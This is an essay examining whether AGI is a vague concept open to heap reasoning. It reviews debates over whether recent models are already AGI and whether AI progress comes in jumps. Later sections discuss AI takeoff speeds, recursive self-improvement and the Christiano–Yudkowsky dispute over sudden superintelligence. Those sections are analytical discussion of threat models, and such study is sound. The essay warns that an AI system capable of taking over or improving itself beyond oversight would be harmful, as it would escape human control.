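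Their main reason is diffusion, the process by which a technology spreads through an economy. Even if AI systems reach a capability threshold that everyone agrees on, other people still have to develop useful products, train workers, reorganise companies and write laws before much changes. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. During the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was remarkable for how long that growth lasted.

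Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, which is how well it can perform specified tasks, from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give a system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on human beings. They therefore think OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than a machine. No laboratory test could show that a system meets this definition, and we could tell that it had done so only in retrospect.

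The argument from diffusion doesn't depend on the tolerance principle. If everyone agreed that AGI means a score of 90 on a certain test, the heap argument would fail, because going from 89 to 90 would turn a system that isn't AGI into one that is. But employers would be no readier for the system at 90 than at 89, so the argument from diffusion would be unaffected.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that there is no clear capability threshold with particular significance. They mean that nothing special happens at a threshold, which is different from a heap argument's claim that no small step crosses one. They even thought it wasn't crazy to call OpenAI's o3, then a new model, AGI, and took this as a sign of how little we learn from the label.

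The best reply is probably that some effects don't have to wait for diffusion. Millions of firms must change how they work before AI transforms the economy, but only one, the one that built the system, has to change before AI transforms AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and that it might bring "some discontinuities in impact" even if wider diffusion stayed slow. They want early warning systems for such self-improvement.

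They could answer that this makes recursive self-improvement the milestone rather than AGI, since we might have either without the other. On some definitions they are right, because a system could do most paid work and be useless at designing AI. But M100 at least equals the best humans at every cognitive task, including AI research, so the two are hard to separate if AGI is defined that strictly. Even then, progress might stay slow for lack of computing power or real-world data, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

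A threshold can also matter without any sudden effect. On the day the first carrier of a new disease lands at an airport, hospitals are no busier than the day before, but the date matters because the disease is much easier to contain before it than after. For similar reasons, Ord plans around the point at which AI can cause dramatic changes to civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of electricity and the internet are good evidence that the benefits of AGI will come slowly, but weaker evidence that we can take our time over precautions, because it takes only one careless owner for a dangerous system to do harm. They would reply that businesses have strong incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that regulators can strengthen those incentives. This is a disagreement about how companies and governments will behave, which a theory of vagueness can't settle.

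### Sceptics who name a missing ability

Many people who doubt that AGI is coming soon point to specific things that current systems lack, which isn't a heap argument. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that a system built like o3, however much its makers improved it, could not acquire new skills from experience without an update to its training. LeCun's list of missing techniques included memory and planning. Someone who says "this isn't AGI, because it can't learn on the job" has given a reason that would no longer apply if a later model could. She may be wrong about the model or about what AGI requires, but we can investigate both.

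We can usually tell the difference by asking what would change the sceptic's mind. If she describes a system she would accept, she thinks AGI is some way off, or perhaps that current methods will never get there. If she admits that the new model has everything she asked for, but still says no because it is only slightly better than the last one, she has started to reason like the spokesperson who could never say yes. A sceptic who adds a new requirement every time a model meets the old one is harder to judge. She may be learning what she meant by "AGI" as the machines improve, which is reasonable. But if she can't say why the new requirement matters, she may be unwilling to let any single release change her answer.

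## Does it follow that AGI is already here?

Anyone who uses the backward argument to show that AGI has arrived must also apply it to systems much weaker than the best of 2026. Suppose a judge who never lets one small step change her answer calls GPT-6 Astra AGI. If we take her back through its training checkpoints one at a time, she must call each of them AGI. One of the early ones presumably writes about as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could produce a fluent paragraph but soon lost its thread, so she must call GPT-2 AGI as well. Suppose we then connect GPT-2 to a pocket calculator and shrink each of its 1.5 billion parameters by a billionth of its original size. This makes no noticeable difference, so she must still call the system AGI. After a billion repetitions, every parameter is zero and only the calculator still works, so by her reasoning the calculator is AGI.

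If the people who say that AGI is already here relied on this argument, we could ignore them. Most of them give other reasons.

### Three kinds of support

Someone can defend the claim that AGI has arrived in at least three ways:

- AGI means a system that can do certain things, and this system can do them.
- We call people intelligent despite their mistakes and gaps, so we should say the same of a machine with similar mistakes and gaps.
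- Any later line would be just as arbitrary as one drawn here, so today's systems must already count.

Only the argument that any line for AGI would be arbitrary is heap reasoning. An argument from a definition fails if the definition is bad or the system doesn't meet it, and neither depends on whether progress is gradual.

The comparison with people looks more like the tolerance principle, because both involve treating like cases alike. But the comparison applies only to systems that are equal in the ways that matter. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, so we could repeat the comparison forever without drifting towards the calculator. The tolerance principle allows a small difference at every step, and these differences add up.

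### AGI as generality

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the chatbots of the day had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They considered these models general because the models could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task, work with images as well as text, converse in dozens of languages, and pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples. They expected people to look back on the models as we look back on ENIAC, the 1945 machine we still call the first general-purpose electronic computer, though it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

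They think of general intelligence as a scorecard with many entries, not a yes-or-no question, but they still see a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers had in mind, while a general one can attempt tasks that nobody planned for. This distinction stops the backward argument well before it reaches the calculator. The distinction is probably blurred, since GPT-2 could already do a few tasks that nobody had trained it for, mostly badly, but it still excludes calculators.

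The weak point is the assumption that generality is enough for AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig granted that the models of 2023 could pass the legal and medical exams but were not qualified lawyers or doctors. A system that attempts everything and does much of it poorly is general, but it doesn't match people across most cognitive tasks.

The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, also emphasizes the word "general". He dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-3 did better on a wide range of language tasks than models built for those tasks. To support this, he imagines showing those researchers a laptop connected to the models of 2026, and he has no doubt that they would call it AGI. They might well, but that would be a first impression, and they could change their minds after a month of trying to get the laptop to do somebody's job.

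Sloan also writes that we will never know exactly when AGI arrived, and compares its arrival to crossing into another state without noticing the sign. A state border is exact whether or not the driver sees it. So the comparison suits an epistemicist, who believes one release is the first AGI even if we can't tell which, better than someone who thinks no single release marks the change from non-AGI to AGI.

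*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, relies on what its author would have asked of AGI in 2018, including thinking, planning and achieving goals. Old criteria are useful because nobody can have adjusted them to exclude the latest model. But people in 2018 probably left out requirements that seemed too obvious to mention, such as that a system able to plan a project should also remember it the following week.

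### Does Claude Opus 4.5 meet OpenAI's definition?

Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. *AI 147 Flash Forward* relays his observation that capabilities had leapt within a few weeks, especially in agents that write code. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra disputed his AGI claim in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that people do a number of useful cognitive things that Opus 4.5 could not yet do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

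The vending machine example doesn't settle much by itself, because a system could fail at that job and still meet OpenAI's definition, which requires it to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work. Cotra's stronger point, made in a footnote, is that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She thinks this explains why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even while beating experts on one-off tasks. Most jobs are long and open-ended, so if she is right, the missing abilities would count against Opus 4.5 in a large share of the economy.

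Ball and Cotra could settle most of this by studying what the model can do in various occupations. If it could do 10% or 90% of the work, they might not need to decide how much counts as "most", but otherwise they would. Cotra concedes that "AGI" is vague and poorly defined, tries to avoid the term, and proposes a different milestone.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, made a milder claim the same month. According to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), she said that by some definitions AI had already surpassed human ability, with coding as the clearest example. Her claim is easy to accept because it leaves open whether those definitions are good ones, and a definition that coding alone could satisfy would not require general intelligence.

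### Tyler Cowen's AGI day

The economist Tyler Cowen went further than most and named a day. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) he wrote that he seriously thought it was AGI. He gave no definition, but suggested asking o3 lots of questions and then considering how much smarter you had expected AGI to be. He said that perhaps AGI is like pornography, and he knows it when he sees it. New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quotes his follow-up, where he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics, and that he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it AGI. By July, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), he was appealing to the original definition of the term.

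Cowen appealed first to recognition, then to a comparison with people, and then to a definition. He never used heap reasoning, which would have been hard to reconcile with proposing a date, because naming the day AGI arrived implies that the previous day's systems were not AGI.

In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected mainly that Cowen had ignored existing definitions of AGI, including those of the people who coined the term, and had not explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models did not.

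If Cowen claims only that o3 is AGI, he doesn't owe an explanation. We can see that a man of 200 cm is tall without knowing the height of the shortest tall man. But if he claims that AGI arrived on 16 April, he does owe one, because he also has to know that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released the month before, was not AGI. Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap.

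Other critics pointed to things o3 did badly. Marcus reports a test by Colin Fraser in which o3 got about 87% of additions right, where a pocket calculator would have got them all. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called that score conclusive evidence against Cowen, while denying that a human-level score would show that a model was AGI. These claims are consistent, because passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient, just as being able to swim is for being a lifeguard. But this kind of objection applies only while models keep failing. Later models have done far better on that benchmark, so anyone who denies that they are AGI needs a different reason.

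Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, said he didn't know whether o3 and Gemini 2.5 were AGI, given the problems of defining the term (quoted in Willison, 2025). He suggested "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. He acknowledged that calculators also fit this description, but said the new models can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody trained them for.

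### The argument in Nature

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argue that, by reasonable standards, current language models already have general intelligence.

They informally define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they accept there is no bright line and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". A heap argument could start the same way, but their point is that we can recognize clear cases without exact boundaries. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at sums. Anyone who agrees that the calculator lacks general intelligence must reject the backward argument.

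Chen and his co-authors seem to treat general intelligence as a vague notion with clear cases at both ends, and they still have to show that language models belong at the human end. As Erika Johnson explains, writing for their university, they try to do this by arguing that general intelligence needs breadth, meaning ability in several domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They don't think it requires perfection, mastery of every subject, a brain like ours or superhuman ability, since no individual person would meet all of these requirements.

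They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think the best models have reached the first two and that few people reach the third. (In a separate study at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.) They argue that we don't look inside other people's heads before calling them intelligent, and that we usually make do with much weaker evidence than we have for these models. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

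They answer most objections by comparing models to people. People have false memories, much as models make things up. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Models need far more examples than a child does, but someone who takes ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who takes one. And the Oracle of Delphi, like a model, answered only when someone asked.

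Each of these comparisons is persuasive on its own, but combining them can lead to heap reasoning. A person who can't move is still intelligent, and so is a person who can't form new memories. It doesn't follow that something with every such gap at once is intelligent, just as it doesn't follow that we can remove every grain from a heap because we can safely remove one. In the comments at Daily Nous, David Duffy likens language models to patients with various neurological deficits, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, but no patient has all of these deficits. Chen and his co-authors can reply that their case is based on what the models do well, and that doing well at the expert tier is a substantial achievement.

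### Objections to the comparison with people

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, objects to judging intelligence by behaviour. In principle, an enormous look-up table could contain a suitable reply to everything anyone might type, and it would pass any written test without being intelligent. When a person answers well, we infer intelligence partly because we know that she has a human brain and isn't copying from her phone. He says a glance is enough to recognize fruit in a shop, but not once you know that people have been working hard to make things that look like fruit.

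Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, on the other side of the debate, noticed a similar problem with exams. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do many related things that the exam didn't cover. A model whose developers tuned it to that kind of question may not be able to do them, so the same mark is weaker evidence in its case. More varied tests would deal with this problem but not Maudlin's, since his table passes every test.

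Maudlin's objection would also apply to M100. If no amount of good output proves intelligence, then a system that equals the best humans at every task might still not be intelligent, and the backward argument would lack its starting point. The objection doesn't affect the question of whether AI will take over most paid work, because a look-up table that did the work would put just as many people out of a job.

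Another commenter, Daniel Story, doubts that the authors keep to one standard, because they define AGI by the tasks humans can do but call it anthropocentric to ask for tasks that involve controlling a body. Will Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively, and he finds the authors' reply about the Oracle of Delphi inadequate on this point. The authors also say that people would call a disembodied alien or a brain in a vat intelligent, but Conner objects that something might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent.

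Kenny Easwaran questions the assumption that humans have general intelligence. The authors acknowledge that some people deny this, but set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. The comparison between machines and humans depends on the assumption, though. If people are merely good at the range of things they happen to need, resembling them doesn't show that a machine is general.

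*Turing cycles* (2026) adds that the commentary slips from general intelligence to AGI. I think this is the most important criticism, because people often expect more of AGI than they do of a person. An ordinary accountant has general intelligence, but she can't also translate Finnish and design bridges. A machine with only her abilities would be generally intelligent by the commentary's standard, but it would fall far short of doing most of the work in an economy. Current models know much more than any accountant, but may still be worse at keeping a client's affairs in order for a year. How near they are to AGI depends on whether we care about breadth of knowledge or the ability to do a job like hers over time.

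### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

At the September launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He predicted that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

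Brockman was vaguer when journalists pressed him. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called the term irrelevant at best. Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term.

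If it is merely "not unreasonable" to say that AGI has arrived, it may be just as reasonable to deny it, and Astra would then be a borderline case. The discussion under *AGI is here* calls such systems "minimum viable AGI", meaning they are advanced enough that calling them AGI is reasonable, but not so advanced that everyone will agree. That seems a fair description of a borderline range, and it gives someone who prefers to say "not yet" no reason to change her mind.

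The Swiss news article *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, published by Blick, objects that nobody can refute the claim that AGI is here as long as AGI is a feeling. That is true of a feeling, but a vague claim can still be false. If Brockman had called a pocket calculator AGI, he would have been wrong, however vague the term is.

His more practical argument, as Blick describes it, is that one system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, using the same software that people use. This supports the claim that Astra is general, but it doesn't show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Blick notes that no single launch result would settle that. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* adds that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

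Much of the excitement came from Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the more favourable of two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called it the best model they had ever tested. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

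The foundation has a sensible reason for this, even if it could look like a change of standard. It defines AGI as efficient learning of new skills and designed the benchmark to measure that, but Business Standard reports its reason as being that the test environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of the places where people have to learn. A high score there removes only one of the reasons to deny that Astra is AGI.

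Altman made a bolder comparison at a conference in Abu Dhabi later in the year. He said that at the beginning of 2026 AI was in most cases not as smart as the best scientists, but that by the time of the conference it was in most cases smarter. Dir.bg's Bulgarian news story *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* notes that he gave no specific evidence. If he could support the claim, he would have a strong argument from comparison with people that did not depend on the vagueness of "AGI".

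### Why an arbitrary line need not be behind us

The claim closest to heap reasoning is a rule that Sloan calls Robin's Razor. If you find yourself sorting out different flavours of generality, he says, it's AGI. He may mean only that an unusual kind of generality is still generality, just as an oddly shaped heap is still a heap. But if he means that a system is AGI once people start to argue about whether it is general enough, the rule turns every borderline case into a clear one. People can argue about whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall without that making him tall.

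The full argument from arbitrary lines would go like this:

1. Some future system, such as M100, would be AGI.
2. Any line between today's best systems and M100 would be arbitrary.
3. So there is no line between them.
4. So today's best systems are AGI.

The mistake is the step from 2 to 3. A university that sets its pass mark at 40 could just as well have chosen 39 or 41, but that doesn't mean a student who scored 5 passed.

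The argument also implies that the calculator is AGI, because if being arbitrary rules out every line ahead of us, it rules out every line behind us too. Anyone who says we have already crossed the line must believe there is one somewhere between the calculator and Astra, and that line will be no less arbitrary than the ones they rejected.

We can check this with the twenty permissible lines, which put the first AGI anywhere from M41 to M60. Here are three places where today's best system might be:

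| Today's best system | Lines it has crossed | Has AGI arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| M35 | 0 of 20 | No |
| M50 | 10 of 20 | Borderline |
| M62 | 20 of 20 | Yes |

The lines are equally arbitrary in every row, but the answer changes, so we can't use their arbitrariness to work out which row we are in. We have to look at what the system can do.

A more modest version of the argument has some merit. If today's best system is like M50, someone can call it AGI without making a mistake, because no later line is better than the one she has chosen. But her line is no better than a later one either, so her neighbour is equally justified in waiting for M55 and doesn't have to call today's system AGI yet.

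Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. They might argue that AGI must still be ahead of us because nobody can say what makes o3 AGI and its predecessor not. Marcus doesn't argue this way, since he has independent reasons for thinking that o3 falls short, but a reader could easily turn his question to Cowen into this argument. It fails because we could ask the same question about M62 or M100, and the lack of an answer would not stop either from being AGI.

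*AGI considered harmful* compares asking when AI passed humans to asking when machines outperformed humans at mechanical tasks, a question its author considers meaningless. There may indeed be no particular year when that happened. But a medieval wheelbarrow couldn't dig at all, and we know that machines have since overtaken us at digging because we have seen that a modern excavator is plainly faster than a person with a spade. To show in the same way that AGI has arrived, someone would have to choose a definition and find a system that exceeds every reasonable threshold for meeting it.

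## What changes if AI progress comes in jumps

If one AI release were far better than the last, AGI could have a clear arrival date even though the term would be as vague as before. In the same way, nobody can say how few hairs make a man bald, but a man with a full head of hair who loses all of it on Tuesday becomes bald on Tuesday. Suppose a company's best system is M38, which is clearly not AGI, and its next is M63, which clearly is. All twenty permissible lines for "AGI" fall between the two, so we could date AGI to the day M63 appeared.

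### Jumps and sharp lines

Whether AI capability jumps is a different question from whether "AGI" has a sharp boundary. For comparison, "millionaire" has a sharp boundary and "rich" has a vague one. A woman who saves a little every week becomes a millionaire on a particular day, but she doesn't become rich on any particular day. If she wins ten million pounds in a lottery instead, she becomes both on the day of the draw.

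There are four combinations for AGI:

| | "AGI" is sharp | "AGI" is vague |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rises smoothly | AGI arrives when capability crosses the line | AGI arrives over a period, with no exact date |
| Capability jumps | AGI arrives with the jump that crosses the line | AGI arrives with the jump if it clears the whole borderline range |

A jump that ends inside the borderline range doesn't settle the date. If a lottery win takes somebody from poverty to a comfortable income, her friends may still argue about whether she is rich. Similarly, if M50 follows M38, people can reasonably disagree about whether AGI has arrived. If M63 comes next, ten of the permissible lines make M50 the first AGI and the other ten make M63 the first. That leaves only two possible dates, but neither is better than the other.

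The jump must also cover every ability that AGI requires, since a model that improved sharply only in mathematics might remain a borderline case. If M63 was trained over three months, its checkpoints might form their own sorites series. We could then say only that AGI arrived sometime during those three months, which is still precise enough for most purposes.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, defines a discontinuity in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past trends. The group measures a discontinuity's size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 points a year and then rises by 30 in a day, the discontinuity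 is 15 years.

The group excludes cases where a measure rises from zero. When a company sells the first scooter of a new brand, the number of those scooters rises from zero to one, which equals infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. If "AGI" has a sharp boundary, the number of AGIs will also rise from zero to one, even if the first AGI is barely better than the system before it.

To find out how common discontinuities are, the group examined 38 trends in the history of technology. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. Another five were worth between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the best guess at a trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trend was too unclear for this to be remarkable. These are some of the clear cases, with sizes from the results that AI Impacts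 (2015) published and later updated:

| Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
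| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends contained at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends where they expected to find them. Grace treats the figure as an upper bound at best.

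The size of a jump also depends on what we measure and what we expected. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The steamship Great Eastern, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was roughly 400 years ahead of the trend if we expected ships to grow linearly or exponentially. But it was only 11 to 13 years ahead if we extend the even steeper curve that warships had been following.

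Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well it did its main job. The researchers found 73 discontinuities in the 16 feature trends and two, neither large, in the six performance trends. This is some reason to expect fewer jumps in AI's general usefulness than in its score on a particular test, although six trends are not many. The survey included two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and found no discontinuity of even ten years in either.

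### How steady progress can produce a jump

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that nobody could use until it passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could travel at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Over the next sixteen years, aeroplanes became faster and flew further without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. The first one with enough range crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

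The missile is an even clearer case. It coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it is travelling extremely fast when it starts to coast. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

AI might follow the same pattern because its abilities are uneven. A system that excels at mathematics but can't learn on the job is like a fast aeroplane without the range to cross the ocean. If a later system learns well enough to hold down a job, then from its first day it may do much of that job far better than a person. AI Impacts considers an argument of this kind using the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough for the roads.

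The group replies that a new technology rarely has to replace a person all at once. An aeroplane that can fly only halfway across the Atlantic is useless for crossing it, but an accountant can give half her work to a machine and do the rest herself. This makes a sudden change in the economy less likely. A system could still become AGI suddenly, because many definitions require it to do all the work without the accountant.

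### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known dispute about jumps in AI is between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so he was predicting a period when AI had already transformed the economy but was not yet overwhelmingly powerful. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

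Christiano's best argument against big jumps is about incentives. Before anyone can build an incredibly intelligent AI, someone can probably build a slightly worse one that is still extremely valuable. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. A big jump requires everyone to have missed a cheap and enormously profitable improvement. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. Its sales would leap when somebody set one up, but most chief executives would have thought of it sooner.

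Yudkowsky replies (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021) that a slightly worse machine may have hardly any of the effect of a better one. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile of uranium and graphite was almost able to sustain one, but it didn't produce nearly as much power. He also says that a year before Bitcoin, there was no currency that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He agrees that we can always find something that changed smoothly if we look back carefully enough, but he denies that the results people care about must have changed smoothly too.

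Alexander's favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and people. He says the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimps, and again from chimps to humans. Nothing very dramatic followed from the first increase, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for mathematical ability. Chimps gain little from being slightly better at science, so easy improvements could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want their systems to be useful and would take such improvements as soon as they found them. Yudkowsky responds that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to a chimp's brain produced abilities that extended to nuclear engineering. So designs with this property exist, and AI researchers might come across one.

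Yudkowsky seems right that such designs exist, but we can't infer from this how large a step researchers will take when they reach one. A company can first build and sell a small or partial version. Alexander came to think that the comparison with chimps deserves little weight.

The example is also weaker evidence for a jump than it appears. Our common ancestor with chimps lived about seven million years ago, and there were many intermediate species. Alexander calculates that this is the same fraction of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period as one year is of the history of AI. If AI went from chimp level to human level in a year, progress could be continuous and still leave very little time to argue about borderline cases. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but not something you would want to ski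 down.

Neither side has to take a position on what "AGI" means. But if Christiano is right, companies will probably sell systems like M45 and M55 before anyone builds M60, and people will have time to argue over each one. If Yudkowsky is right, the last system the public sees before AGI may be one that hardly anyone would call AGI.

### The case for a new kind of system

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, defended a newer version of the view that AI progress will come in jumps in his 2025 essays *Foom & Doom*. He doubts that language models will become AGI and expects a different kind of system that learns more like a human brain. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, which would take a team of thirty at most a year.

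Much of this depends on whether language models can be made to keep learning after their training ends. A reader discussing Byrnes's views at Astral Codex Ten summarizes one of his arguments: developers can't turn a system that learned by imitation into a continual learner, and would have to train it as one from the start. Another reader replies that language models have for some time also learned by other methods, such as practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. He suspects that companies have left out continual learning because it is impractical and expensive, not because it is impossible.

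Even if Byrnes is right about the missing ability, it may come in degrees. The same discussion includes the example of a machine that learns from experience but has to be shown a task 500 or 1,000 times, when a person would need five or ten. It would be a continual learner but nearly useless as an employee. If later versions needed 300 repetitions, then 100, then 30, we would have another sorites series. To expect a jump, we would need a reason to think the first continual learner would learn quickly or soon make itself do so.

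In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that even if language models can never be AGI and researchers need a new paradigm, AGI wouldn't necessarily be far away, because that also depends on how new the paradigm must be. His list of landmarks includes modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024.

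### How large were the recent jumps?

The reasoning models of 2024 show how much a new method can speed up progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the record rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three months later, o1-mini raised it by another 6.64 points, which would have taken 2.2 years at the earlier rate. That put o1-mini about two years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts wouldn't include this rise in its survey, which counts only jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The earlier trend covers only fifteen months, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact figure.

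The rate of progress after the jump may be more important. From September 2024 to June 2026, the record rose by about 15 points a year, five times as fast as before. Grace noticed a similar pattern in older technologies. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She says this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect progress to stay fast rather than return to the old rate.

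These figures fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, since the biggest advance on the index was modest and several companies soon had better models. But they are weak evidence about what will happen near AGI, because Yudkowsky expects the decisive change to come from a system that passes a threshold, and earlier systems could improve steadily without passing it. World output has never doubled in four years, but that doesn't help much yet either, since Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary growth until the end and Christiano expected ordinary growth until AI became much more powerful.

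Measuring jumps in years of progress can also miss the kind that matters for dating AGI. At 15 points a year on this index, a ten-year discontinuity would be 150 points, about four times the whole climb from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. But if the borderline range for AGI is 10 points wide, a model could cross it in one release with only eight months' worth of progress. AGI would then have an arrival date, even though nobody studying the trend would see a discontinuity.

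In a field that is barely advancing, a jump could equal many years of progress without giving AGI an arrival date. If the record rose by a tenth of a point a year, a 2-point advance would equal twenty years of progress but could still leave the best system deep inside the borderline range. To tell whether a jump dates AGI, we need to compare its size in points, rather than years, with the width of that range.

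### Sharp lines on smooth variables

Even if capability rises smoothly, something that depends on it can change sharply. Heating water is an example. Warming a pan of water from 97 to 98 degrees Celsius takes about as much heat as warming it from 98 to 99, and each step just makes the water hotter. But at 100 degrees, at sea level, the water boils. Someone who argued that one more degree never makes water boil would be wrong about the last degree, for reasons that physics can explain.

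Even so, the change takes time. Boiling all the water away takes more than five times as much heat as bringing it from its freezing point to its boiling point. So a process can approach a sharp threshold smoothly and still change slowly after reaching it.

A feedback loop can also have a sharp threshold. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The chain reaction dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In a debate with Christiano about self-improving AI, Yudkowsky used this example to answer the claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He said there was a huge difference in behaviour between a factor of 0.999 and a factor of 1.001.

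We can check this by starting with 1,000 splits and multiplying by the factor in each round:

| Rounds | Factor 0.999 | Factor 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 | Fewer than 1 | About 22 million |

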